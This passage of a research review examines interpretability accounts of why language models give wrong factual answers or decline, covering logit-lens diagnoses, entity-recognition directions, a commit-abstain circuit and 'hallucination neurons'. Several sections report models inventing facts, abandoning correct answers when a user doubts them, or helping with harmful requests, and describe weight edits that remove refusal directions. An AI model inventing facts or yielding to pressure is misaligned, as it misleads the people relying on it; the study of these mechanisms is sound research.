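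The experiment is weak even as a test of sufficiency. The run that receives the faulty state should answer correctly, but at the average margin of 2.3, the wrong answer is still about ten times as probable as the right one. That average also contradicts the main text, which says that only noise bringing the margin below 1 was kept. The main text and the appendix give different sizes for the noise. The main text sets it at three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, while the appendix uses a standard deviation of 1 because the value from Meng and colleagues, about 0.15, often changed too little.

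More fundamentally, the noised run is not an example of normal recall. Noise that hides "Toulouse" removes the support for "Paris" without supplying "Atlanta". The margin falls because the noised input no longer identifies the city. For the same reason, patching in the opposite direction would not properly test necessity. Both tests would work better with a reworded prompt that the model answers correctly.

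One patching result supports the diagnosis. Lower MLPs at the subject mattered most in failed enrichment, while upper attention heads just before the answer mattered most in failed extraction. This difference was guaranteed in the first version of the paper, because Yu and colleagues had sorted the errors by their patching effects (31.9% early and 68.1% late in Llama-2). In the revision, they sorted the errors with the logit lens, so the patching results could have contradicted the diagnosis.

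### Differences outside the network

Yu and colleagues also looked for differences that don't depend on reading the model's internal layers. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Measure | Failed enrichment | Failed extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Association of the subject with the right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of the subject with the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Robustness of the wrong answer to noise | 0.86 | 0.45 |
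| Uncertainty (entropy of the output) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Association is the inner product of the input vectors for the subject and the answer. Yu and colleagues argue that in failed extraction, a strong association with a wrong answer, such as Toulouse with Paris, overwhelms a weaker association with the right one. The wrong answer's lead is larger in failed extraction than in failed enrichment (0.52 against 0.34). But the right answer's association in failed extraction is also higher than that of either the right or the wrong answer in failed enrichment, as we would expect if these subjects were simply better known.

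Robustness is the share of noise samples that fail to make the model prefer the right answer. Noise made the model prefer the right answer 55% of the time in failed extraction and 14% in failed enrichment. One interpretation is that in failed extraction the model has already retrieved the right answer and is one step from giving it. But hiding a well-known subject would also remove the association behind the wrong answer, so the preference could reverse even if the model hadn't retrieved the right one.

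The uncertainty figures contradict the text, which says the model is less certain in failed enrichment. That was true of Llama-2 in the first version (4.39 against 4.17), and the sentence seems not to have been updated when the numbers changed.

### The repair

The repair is a form of fine-tuning on questions the model got wrong. The ordinary loss rewards the right answer at the output, and Yu and colleagues add two terms computed with the logit lens:

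loss = ordinary loss − λ × (Σ log P_MLP(right) + Σ log(P_att(right) / P_att(wrong)))

The MLP term pushes MLP outputs towards the right answer. The attention term pushes attention outputs towards the right answer and away from the wrong one. λ sets the weight of both terms. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. In the table, "fixed" is accuracy on GPT-4's paraphrases of the training questions, and "kept" is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

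| Model and training | Natural Questions: fixed / kept | TruthfulQA: fixed / kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, ordinary | 41.8% / 82.3% | 44.1% / 96.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, with added terms | 47.6% / 95.5% | 48.2% / 95.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, ordinary | 37.9% / 89.9% | 34.7% / 96.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B, with added terms | 46.9% / 92.4% | 45.9% / 93.5% |
| GPT-J, ordinary | 34.4% / 86.0% | 46.0% / 92.3% |
| GPT-J, with added terms | 43.8% / 89.4% | 49.7% / 95.8% |

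The added terms fixed 4 to 11 percentage points more errors than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, and on Natural Questions they also preserved more correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning used the right answers too, so the gain comes from the added terms. This is good evidence of control, since answers taught by training the internal outputs directly evidently carry over better to new wordings.

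The repair's success is much weaker evidence about what caused the errors. Training supplies the right answers, so the model may have learned facts it lacked, and the test covers only new wordings of those same facts. The repair also trains layers 20 to 25, in the upper half of each network, although the diagnosis blames lower MLPs for failed enrichment. If enrichment had failed, this repair would have worked around the fault in the lower MLPs. The main results combine failed enrichment and failed extraction. Training with one added term at a time, on errors sorted by failure type beforehand, would make this a crossover test.

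Yu and colleagues see a similar pattern in two of the methods they compared with theirs. MEND, which edits given answers into the weights, fixed 39.8% of Llama-2's errors on Natural Questions and 33.7% on TruthfulQA. DoLa, which contrasts the logits of later and earlier layers and never receives the answer, fixed 27.0% and 43.4%. In the other two models, MEND also fixed more errors than DoLa on Natural Questions and fewer on TruthfulQA. Yu and colleagues infer that errors on Natural Questions often come from missing knowledge and errors on TruthfulQA from confusion between candidates. But the models had to write their own answers on Natural Questions, while on TruthfulQA they only had to rank given options. A prompt with five worked examples also did better on TruthfulQA in all three models, so the format may explain much of DoLa's advantage there.

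### Later tests of failed enrichment

None of the later studies repeats this procedure, but several test parts of the diagnosis on newer models. The best evidence for failed enrichment comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 such models on facts about a subject shown in a picture and on the same facts with the subject named in text. They discarded questions where the model misidentified the pictured subject. Eleven models still did worse with pictures. LLaVA-MORE-8B, for example, answered 23% correctly, compared with 41% for the text model it was built on.

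Some vision-language models recall facts less well when the subject is shown in a picture than when it is named in text. One proposed explanation is that these models recognise the pictured subject only in their middle layers, after the early MLPs that should have enriched it. Probes supported this, detecting the subject late in three LLaVA models but early in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, whose recall is little or no worse with pictures.

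For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that it got wrong but its text model got right. They copied the text model's early MLP outputs for the subject into the LLaVA model's run. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions and 13% when they used back-patching.

This comes close to a test of necessity, and the text model's correct answers are reasonable evidence that the fact was stored. However, the copied outputs may already contain the answer. The patched position was also chosen because it most favoured the text model's answer, while the random positions were not selected this way. Patching the outputs saved from one question into a different question about the same subject would show whether the patch restores enrichment or just supplies an answer. The result also concerns late recognition of a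 picture, which can't explain a failure on a subject named in text.

Where enrichment happens is less certain than people assume when they make this diagnosis. Choe and colleagues found differences even within the Llama family. Blocking early MLP layers greatly reduced subject information in Llama 3.1 8B, while blocking early attention layers clearly reduced it in Llama 3.2 3B.

### Later tests of failed extraction

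In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) used a causal measure to classify errors about subjects named in text. They blocked attention from the last token to the subject in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B (both from 2024) and measured how much the output changed. They classified an error as *associated* with the subject if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. One associated error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city with which he has strong ties.

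The unassociated errors resemble failed enrichment. In Llama, the subject's vector was about 5% shorter in the middle layers than for correct answers, and attention carried less from it to the last token. But these errors made up 94% of answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, so many of them probably concern facts the model never stored.

In associated errors, the subject's vector had its normal length, and attention carried as much information from it as in correct answers. The attention result follows partly from the sorting rule, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge, but corrupting the subject's vector or the last token's vector also had similar effects in both groups. So if extraction fails in these cases, the attention heads move the wrong attribute at normal strength rather than too little information. Alternatively, the model may have learned a misleading association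 and retrieve it as it would a fact.

The similarity also makes associated errors harder to detect. A probe on attention weights, the signal that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.92, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.58. Using the subject's popularity instead gave AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.48, respectively.

Only 16% of Llama 3's errors (1,406 of 8,787) were classified as associated, while Yu and colleagues' rule assigned 78% of Llama-2's errors to failed extraction. The models and questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that the two rules classify errors differently. The threshold for counting an error as associated is also arbitrary, since many correct answers presumably fall below their own average.

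Extraction may also fail because too little information about the requested relation reaches the final position. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the vector at the final position from one prompt into another in four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the vector came from a prompt about the language of Japan and went into one about the capital of France, the typical answer was "French" after a middle-layer patch and "Japanese" after a late-layer patch. The copied relation thus began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the copied subject did. Agarwal studied recall in general rather than errors, but a weak relation signal could make a model give a true attribute of the right subject that answers a different question. The first version of Yu and colleagues' paper reports that many late-site errors in GPT-2 XL are of this kind.

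The attention heads that produce the wrong answer may be responding normally to faulty input. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested this in a task where the model chooses between two names. It examined 137 errors in which certain heads copied the wrong name. Giving those heads the altered signal from earlier heads, while holding their other inputs at reference values, reproduced the wrong choice in 120 cases. Changing how the right name was represented for retrieval reproduced it in 35. A comparable experiment on recall errors would show whether failed extraction starts in the extracting heads or in their inputs.

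### Verdict on the four criteria

Yu and colleagues established neither necessity nor sufficiency. Their patching gives weak evidence of sufficiency, because the receiving run usually still favoured the wrong answer. Venhoff and colleagues provide partial evidence that failed enrichment is necessary for some errors, but only for questions about pictures. There is no comparable test for failed extraction.

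The sorting rule requires the right answer, so it can't predict which new questions will fail. But the diagnosis does make predictions that are easy to check. If enrichment failed, the model should also do badly on other questions about the same subject. If extraction failed, it should answer many of those questions correctly, and its wrong answer to the original question should often be another attribute of the subject.

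The repair is specific in one respect, because it preserves most correct answers. But it fails as a test of the diagnosis because it supplies the missing answers, acts on layers other than the lower MLPs blamed for failed enrichment, and doesn't distinguish that fault from failed extraction. Lu and colleagues' two multilingual repairs came closer, but only one acted mainly on its intended stage.

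The diagnosis partly meets the standard of agreement between methods. In the revised study, the logit lens and patching pointed to the same stage for each class of error. The agreement is less convincing for failed extraction, because the sorting rule defines that class only as the remaining errors, in which the right answer ranked highly at some point.

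## Diagnoses that blame the decision to answer

Yu and colleagues treat a factual error as a fault in retrieving the answer. Other researchers ask why the model answered instead of saying that it didn't know. On their accounts, a signal that should make the model decline is too weak, or something overrides it.

Most of the errors these accounts cover are not recall failures. A model that invents a birthplace for an obscure athlete has usually stored no birthplace, so the best it could do is decline. The accounts become relevant to recall when a model declines to state a fact it has stored, or when it answers wrongly about a subject it recognises and for which it may have stored the right answer. Even then, they explain why the model answered or declined, but not why it gave a particular wrong answer or missed the right one.

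### Features for known and unknown subjects

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proposed that models carry an internal signal for whether they recognise the subject of a question. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, all released in 2024. They asked the models for attributes of nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. As they acknowledge, a model can know a subject and still miss the attributes they asked about, so the unknown group may contain some recall failures.

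They then searched sparse autoencoder features at the subject's last token. For unknown subjects, a feature's score was

separation score = share of unknown subjects on which it is active − share of known subjects on which it is active

For known subjects, they reversed the two terms. They took each feature's lowest score across the four types of subject and chose the feature for which this was highest, which rules out a feature that works only for films. The scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and then levelled off.

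The two chosen features also worked on new material. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the known feature was active on 6% of titles in Gemma 2 2B and the unknown feature on 53%. Neither feature simply tracked how predictable the words of a name were, since the correlations with token probability stayed below 0.07. Still, the unknown feature was inactive on almost half of the songs, even though the model almost certainly did not know them. If a model can answer because this feature is inactive, Gemma should invent facts mainly about those songs and decline to discuss the others. Checking this would require only the model's answers.

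### Steering and removing the direction

The causal tests used the chat versions of the models, which their developers had trained to decline some questions. Ferrando and colleagues asked 100 questions about unknown subjects and counted refusals that cited a lack of information. They added the unknown direction at the subject's last token and at the tokens that end the user's message. In Gemma 2 2B this raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of subject. Adding the known direction lowered refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B it didn't lower them at all. As controls, they steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

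They also removed the unknown direction from the model's weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they computed

W(new) = W − W dᵀd

where d is the direction, written as a row vector of length one. After this edit no component can write anything along d. The edited Gemma 2 2B refused much less often, and the larger models showed the same pattern more weakly.

The weight edit tests the diagnosis better than the steering does. The diagnosis is that the model answers a question about an unknown subject, when it should refuse, because a signal is missing. Deleting the direction removes that signal from runs that would otherwise have ended in a refusal, and many of them then end in an answer. This is evidence that losing the signal is enough to cause the error. However, the edit removes the direction at every layer and position, which could also affect anything else the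 model uses it for, and the ten random features are controls only for the steering.

Steering adds the missing signal, as a test of necessity should, but it adds far too much. Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the activation. If the steering direction is roughly at right angles to the activation, the steered activation is 2.2 times as long as the original and points mostly along the steering direction. A test of necessity would add only as much of the signal as the model produces when it declines to answer without steering.

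The sample outputs suggest that the effect is also erratic. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered Gemma 2 2B invented an answer (Berlin). With steering, it declined at strengths of 200, 300 and 400, described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600. At 700 and above, the text began to break down.

Another experiment bears more directly on recall. Two of the heads that extract attributes in Gemma 2 2B attend more to the subject when it is known. Steering with the unknown direction, at a milder strength of 100, reduced attention to known subjects, and steering with the known direction increased attention to unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues compared the average change across later heads with the change produced by steering with each of ten random features. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the known or unknown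 direction had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

| Direction | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (should raise attention) | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Unknown (should lower attention) | 9 | 1 | 10 |

In the 9B model, the second-best unknown feature did much better, with 9 of 10. These results suggest how failing to recognise a subject could cause a true recall failure. The extracting heads may attend to the subject too weakly to retrieve the facts the model has about it. To test this, a researcher could take errors that pass the storage check, measure the unknown feature in each, and set that feature to its level in a correct run on the same fact.

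### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller mechanism for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model's MLP layers from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than its neurons, and traced which features led to a given output. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by intervening in the original model.

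When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Features that are active on any prompt in chat format feed into this group, so refusal seems to be the default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known subjects and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

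Most of the interventions fitted this account. Activating the known-subject and known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing the known-answer features on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they captured only part of the mechanism.

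The study also examined an error that Haiku made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined. Several known-subject and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, while the known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Suppressing these features strongly enough on the Karpathy question produced a refusal, and activating them on the Batson question produced an invented paper. On this account, Haiku answered because the familiar name had switched off the default refusal.

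These two prompts come close to a proper test, because the Batson run can serve as the matched correct run. A researcher would only have to swap the features' natural activation levels between the two runs. The published interventions moved the answers in the right direction, but such interventions generally had to be strong, so they may show that the features can control refusal and not that they caused the original error.

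The account also doesn't explain why Haiku failed to recall a paper Karpathy wrote. Karpathy has written well-known papers, and Haiku may have stored some of their titles. If it had, declining to answer would also have been a failure. Lindsey and colleagues call the ImageNet paper a reasonable guess, given Karpathy's association with deep learning, and focus on why Haiku did not decline.

It is unknown how many errors arise this way. The researchers' method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample.

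### Later tests of entity recognition

Work on newer models confirms that such directions can control refusals but weakens the claim that they explain errors. The clearest example is *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), which asked Gemma-4-12B in Polish about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Brzezinka computed a familiarity direction as the mean activation on famous athletes minus the mean on the obscure and invented ones. Subtracting it raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it lowered refusals for the others from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them.

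The vectors that did this were only about 39% and 13% as long as the activations by Brzezinka's scaling, so this steering was much weaker than Ferrando and colleagues', although it acted at every position. Random directions of the same length produced no refusals but badly degraded the output, so they are a weaker control than a direction fitted to shuffled labels would be.

The refusals that occurred without steering only partly fit the account. Among famous athletes, the model mostly refused to answer about those least familiar to it, and a familiarity probe separated refusals from answers with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of these refusals may be recall failures caused by weak recognition. Among obscure and invented athletes, where the error is an invented biography, familiarity hardly separated refusals from answers (an AUROC of about 0.6, not reliably above chance). A lack of familiarity therefore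 does not explain why the model refused to answer about one unknown athlete and invented a biography for another, even though steering along the same direction controlled both outcomes. Brzezinka claims that steering along this direction has a strong effect, but leaves open whether the model's natural refusals depend on it.

Refusal also depends on factors other than familiarity. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. The largest models that Brzezinka tested from three other families never declined in 1,600 answers each, although probes could separate real from invented subjects in all of them (AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93). These models have a familiarity signal, so its absence can't explain their errors, but the signal has no visible effect on whether they answer.

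Whether a model answers also depends on the relation the question asks about. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four chat models on questions about invented subjects, using 15 relations. The models answered more often when a linear function of the subject's vector could approximate the relation, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. A likely reason is that such a function yields a plausible answer for any subject, known or not.

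Other results make it doubtful that any single direction is responsible for these failures. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Ferrando and colleagues had their greatest success. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated real subjects from invented ones. Yet multiplying the activity of a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 left refusals unchanged, and steering along the average difference between invented and real subjects made the model refuse less.

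This means that a feature can detect unfamiliar subjects very well and have no control over refusal. It doesn't contradict the earlier result outright, because Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22, after the extraction heads that Ferrando and colleagues examined, and multiplying a feature does nothing when it is inactive. Galeone and colleagues' best intervention rotated the steering direction by 15 degrees towards the words that open a refusal. It made the model decline for 73% of the invented subjects in one new set and 60% in another, and for 1.8% of real subjects.

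Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used a probe, a sparse autoencoder and direct optimisation to find three directions in Qwen3-1.7B that lay 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing along any of them turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like a refusal, so the effect is not specific to one direction. Only about a third of those replies turned out to be refusals, and forcing the model to begin with the same words, without intervening on its activations, gave the same share. The directions therefore seem to control how a reply begins. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, so it does not appear to affect stored knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues detected refusals by stock phrases, so it would be worth checking whether those replies also ended as refusals.

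### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, look for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers, whatever the reason. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3, on three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in KUQ concern things nobody knows, such as future events, while those in SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue come with text that lacks the necessary information. They state that they do not address wrong answers to answerable questions, so their study excludes nearly everything this report calls a recall failure.

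They measure the model's preference before it produces any text:

Δ(x) = highest logit of any committing token − highest logit of any abstaining token

The abstaining tokens are 17 words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and every other token counts as committing. A positive Δ means the model favors answering, so on unanswerable questions Δ serves as the error margin. The sign of Δ matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

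Like any difference between logits, Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from heads and MLP layers. To find the ones that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attach a gate to each candidate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and proceed in three steps:

1. They adjust all the gates together, with the model's weights frozen, to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
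2. They continue from there while pushing every gate towards 1. Parts whose gates stay below 0.5 are labelled *abstention-promoting*.
3. They return to the result of step 1 and push every gate towards 0. Parts whose gates stay above 0.5 are labelled *commitment-promoting*.

The circuit excludes parts that simply respond to the pressure. The median circuit contained 5.2% of a model's heads and MLP layers, with a range from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B. The search considered only 72 to 87 candidates per model, which limited the circuit's size in advance. But in three models, quadrupling the number of candidates added at most two heads and two MLP layers, so the limit seems to have had little effect.

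Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up a commitment to answer in earlier layers, and that the later push to abstain is often too weak to reverse it. Their best evidence is a comparison of unanswerable questions that the model answered with ones it declined. In both groups, the accumulated contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the network. They then turned sharply negative in the runs that ended in abstention and kept rising for a while in the others. The final sign of Δ defines the two groups, so they had to differ by the end, but they could have diverged earlier.

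The gating analysis compares answerable with unanswerable questions, so it finds parts that respond differently to the two kinds. These aren't necessarily the parts that go wrong when a model answers a question it should decline. The claim about early commitment is also weaker than the text suggests. According to the text, more than twice as many commitment-promoting as abstention-promoting parts have appeared by 60% to 70% of the way through every model, but the appendix gives ratios below two for six of the ten models.

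### Why removing "commitment" produces answers

The ablation results fit these labels poorly. The table gives the share of all test questions on which the preference flipped, averaged over the ten models, and the change in how well Δ separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Parts ablated | Abstention became an answer | Answer became an abstention | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
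| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Removing the second group mostly made models answer, though they should abstain more if that group promoted commitment. Only Gemma 3 4B showed the expected pattern. Nguyen and colleagues call the overall result counterintuitive, and suggest that the commitment-promoting parts maintain the difference in Δ between answerable and unanswerable questions, so removing them collapses it. The fall in AUROC supports this, since ablating random sets of the same size lowered AUROC by only 0.069. Nguyen and colleagues think the abstention-promoting parts act as a correction that matters mainly for borderline questions.

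Judging by the appendix, some of the result may have a simpler explanation. The labels depend on where a part's contribution to Δ is *larger*, not on its sign. In the table below, part Q is the example from the appendix and part P is its mirror image.

| Part | Contribution on answerable questions | Contribution on unanswerable questions | Label | Effect of removal on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
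| P | −0.3 | −1.5 | Commitment-promoting | Δ rises by 1.5 |
| Q | +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting | Δ falls by 1.5 |

Part P pushes the model toward abstention on every question, and most strongly on unanswerable ones, as a good abstention mechanism should. The method still labels it commitment-promoting. Removing many parts like P would turn abstentions into answers, as the ablation did. Counting how many parts have an effect that matches their label would show how much of the ablation result this explains.

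The first row of the ablation table depends heavily on two models. In Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, ablating the abstention-promoting parts turned 53% and 45% of all cases from abstention to answer. Across the other eight models, flips from abstention to answer and the reverse were almost equally common, at about 9% each.

Amplification fits the labels better. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting parts lowered the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the overall error rate stayed at about 31%, so changing the threshold for answering might have had the same effect. In five of the ten models, however, doubling the output of the commitment-promoting parts made the average Δ on wrongly declined questions more negative, when it should have risen.

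### A classifier that reads the circuit

The largest practical gain comes from a small neural network that Nguyen and colleagues add to the model. It uses the contributions of the circuit's parts to predict whether a question is answerable. Its accuracy was 81.4%, 12.2 points higher than predicting from the sign of Δ, and it cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two datasets not used in training, the average gain was 6.9 points across twelve models. Logistic regression on the same inputs gained 10.6 points on the original benchmarks, so most of the improvement comes from weighing the parts separately instead of adding them up.

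None of this repairs the circuit, because the classifier only decides from outside whether to let the model answer. The classifier's accuracy is also poor evidence about causes. A classifier trained on random parts outside the circuit averaged only 69.4% accuracy, but Nguyen and colleagues had selected the circuit's candidate parts because their contributions differed between answerable and unanswerable questions, so those parts should be better inputs even if they cause nothing.

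Some of the signal may come from the wording of the questions. The gain was largest on KUQ, where unanswerable questions about the future or unsolved problems may be easy to recognise. Kazei shows how to check this by comparing a probe with classifiers given only the question. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for whether the answer would be correct beat the best of these classifiers by at most about three points.

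One of the paper's examples counts against blaming the circuit. Ministral 3B answered a question with a false premise about a Scottish election, even though the circuit's contributions totalled −5.22, in favour of abstaining. Δ was +1.37, so the rest of the network had added about 6.6 in favour of answering. In this case the circuit worked as it should, and the error came from outside it.

### How both accounts measure up

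There is strong evidence that the entity-recognition mechanism controls refusals. The evidence for the commit-abstain account is good for prediction but weaker for control. Neither account has been tested on errors that pass the storage check, so the verdicts below concern whether a model answers or declines, not its recall of stored facts.

| Criterion | Entity recognition | Commit-abstain circuit |
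|---|---|---|
| Necessity and sufficiency | Deleting the unknown direction gives partial evidence of sufficiency. For necessity there is little beyond the Karpathy example. | Not established. Ablation often contradicts the labels, and the study does not patch parts between answering and abstaining runs. |
| Held-out errors | The features detect unfamiliar subjects in new data, but familiarity did not predict which unknown athletes Gemma-4-12B would invent facts about. | The classifier detects unanswerable questions in new datasets. It does not predict what a model will answer. |
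| Specific repair | Strong steering also makes models refuse famous subjects. The rotated direction of Galeone and colleagues is more selective, but it recovers no facts. | Amplification trades one kind of error for another, and the classifier leaves the circuit as it was. |
| Agreement between methods | Several methods can change refusals, but they do not single out one direction, and some features that detect unfamiliar subjects have no effect. | Repeated gating finds the same parts, but ablation and amplification disagree about what the commitment-promoting parts do. |

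## The diagnosis of hallucination neurons

In the most fine-grained diagnosis, individual neurons cause hallucination. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons are enough to predict whether its answer is false. They called these hallucination neurons and argued that they cause over-compliance, a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of telling the truth. Within a year, several other researchers had tested the claim or a close variant of it.

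### From trivia answers to a list of neurons

Gao and colleagues found the neurons in three steps:

1. They put each TriviaQA question to the model ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining.
2. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the words of its answer.
3. They trained a logistic regression to recognise wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which contribute more when the answer is wrong, are the hallucination neurons.

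The contribution of a neuron at one token is

contribution = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖m‖

where a is the neuron's activation, w is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and m is the whole output of its MLP layer. This measures how large a neuron's contribution is, but not whether it favours the right answer or the wrong one.

The test used six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and new trivia questions, half of them answered wrongly. The classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the classifiers built on the listed neurons were right 66% to 76% of the time. The lists can be very short, with only about nine of the 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

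That model was also the exception on questions about invented subjects, such as who manufactures a nonexistent medicine. Its classifier was right only 43.1% of the time, worse than guessing, although Gao and colleagues describe detection on such questions as robust. The classifiers for the other five models scored 72% to 97%, but this may have been an easy test. The faithful reply is presumably that the subject is unknown, so the classifier only has to distinguish an answer from a refusal. In Mistral 7B, a classifier using random neurons was right 81% of the time.

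Few of these errors are clearly recall failures. Gao and colleagues did not check whether the model had stored the facts, and it may well never have learned the answer to a question it gets wrong ten times out of ten. The two groups of questions probably also differ in how well known their subjects are, so some of the neurons may respond to obscure subjects.

### What scaling the neurons changes

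Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They then measured four kinds of compliance: whether the model accepts a false premise, follows a misleading text, abandons a correct answer when the user doubts it, or helps with a harmful request. They did not measure how often the model got facts wrong. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones.

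Only the test with the doubting user checks that the model can produce the right answer, because the model has to answer correctly before the user objects. Even there, the model errs by giving in to pressure, which is different from failing to retrieve a fact.

They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of detection accuracy and the model's TriviaQA accuracy with the neurons suppressed. This favours lists of neurons whose suppression does little harm to trivia answers, so a good trivia score under suppression would partly reflect the selection. They concede that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons does not control hallucination effectively.

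Gao and colleagues do not describe a comparison with scaling random neurons. Hugo Nguyen made one in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, a replication on Gemma 3 4B. According to *Progress*, a log of the experiments, compliance was 64.2% with the selected neurons suppressed and 70.5% with them tripled, but about 66% in both cases with random neurons. The effect on compliance therefore seems specific to the selected neurons. In *Current results*, Nguyen attributes this effect mainly to the model following supplied text more closely and drifting in its answer format, and judges the strongest single neuron to be an artefact of the regression.

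### Why sparse regression chooses arbitrarily

Such artefacts are a known weakness of the penalty. Suppose neurons A and B always rise and fall together, and the best prediction requires their weights to sum to 2.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Sparse penalty (sum of sizes) | Squared penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three rows predict equally well. The squared penalty favours an even split, but the sparse penalty is the same in every row, so a tiny difference between the neurons decides which one the regression keeps. If A's activity varies 1% more than B's in the training questions, a weight of 1.98 on A has the same effect as a weight of 2 on B, and the regression drops B. With other questions, it might drop A. A neuron's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it lacks the signal.

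Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, proposed five diagnostics for this and related problems. They repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, using TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (real search queries). Detection replicated, with nine neurons in Gemma giving an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia. But their claim to exceed the original results doesn't hold, because they compare their AUROC's margin over chance with Gao and colleagues' margin in accuracy over random neurons.

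The table gives the results for Gemma. Where it lists three figures, they are for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | More than about 30% of selected neurons have a partner correlated above 0.7 | 19 of 22 have one |
| Stability when the training questions are resampled | Average Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
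| Agreement between the sparse and squared penalties | Less than 50% of selected neurons rank as high under both | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Intervention compared with random neurons in the same layers | Random neurons have the same effect | Discussed below |
| Overlap between datasets and models | Jaccard index at or near zero | 0.29, 0.08 and 0 for the three pairs of datasets |

The overlaps under resampling are far above chance, which is practically zero for ten neurons out of 348,160. An index of 0.47 means that two lists of ten share about six neurons. The regression evidently finds a real signal but selects partly different neurons to represent it each time. Resampled training sets also have many questions in common, so lists made from entirely new questions would probably agree less. Vaddi and Vaddi, discussed below, found a similar average overlap of 0.467 when they changed only the random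 seed.

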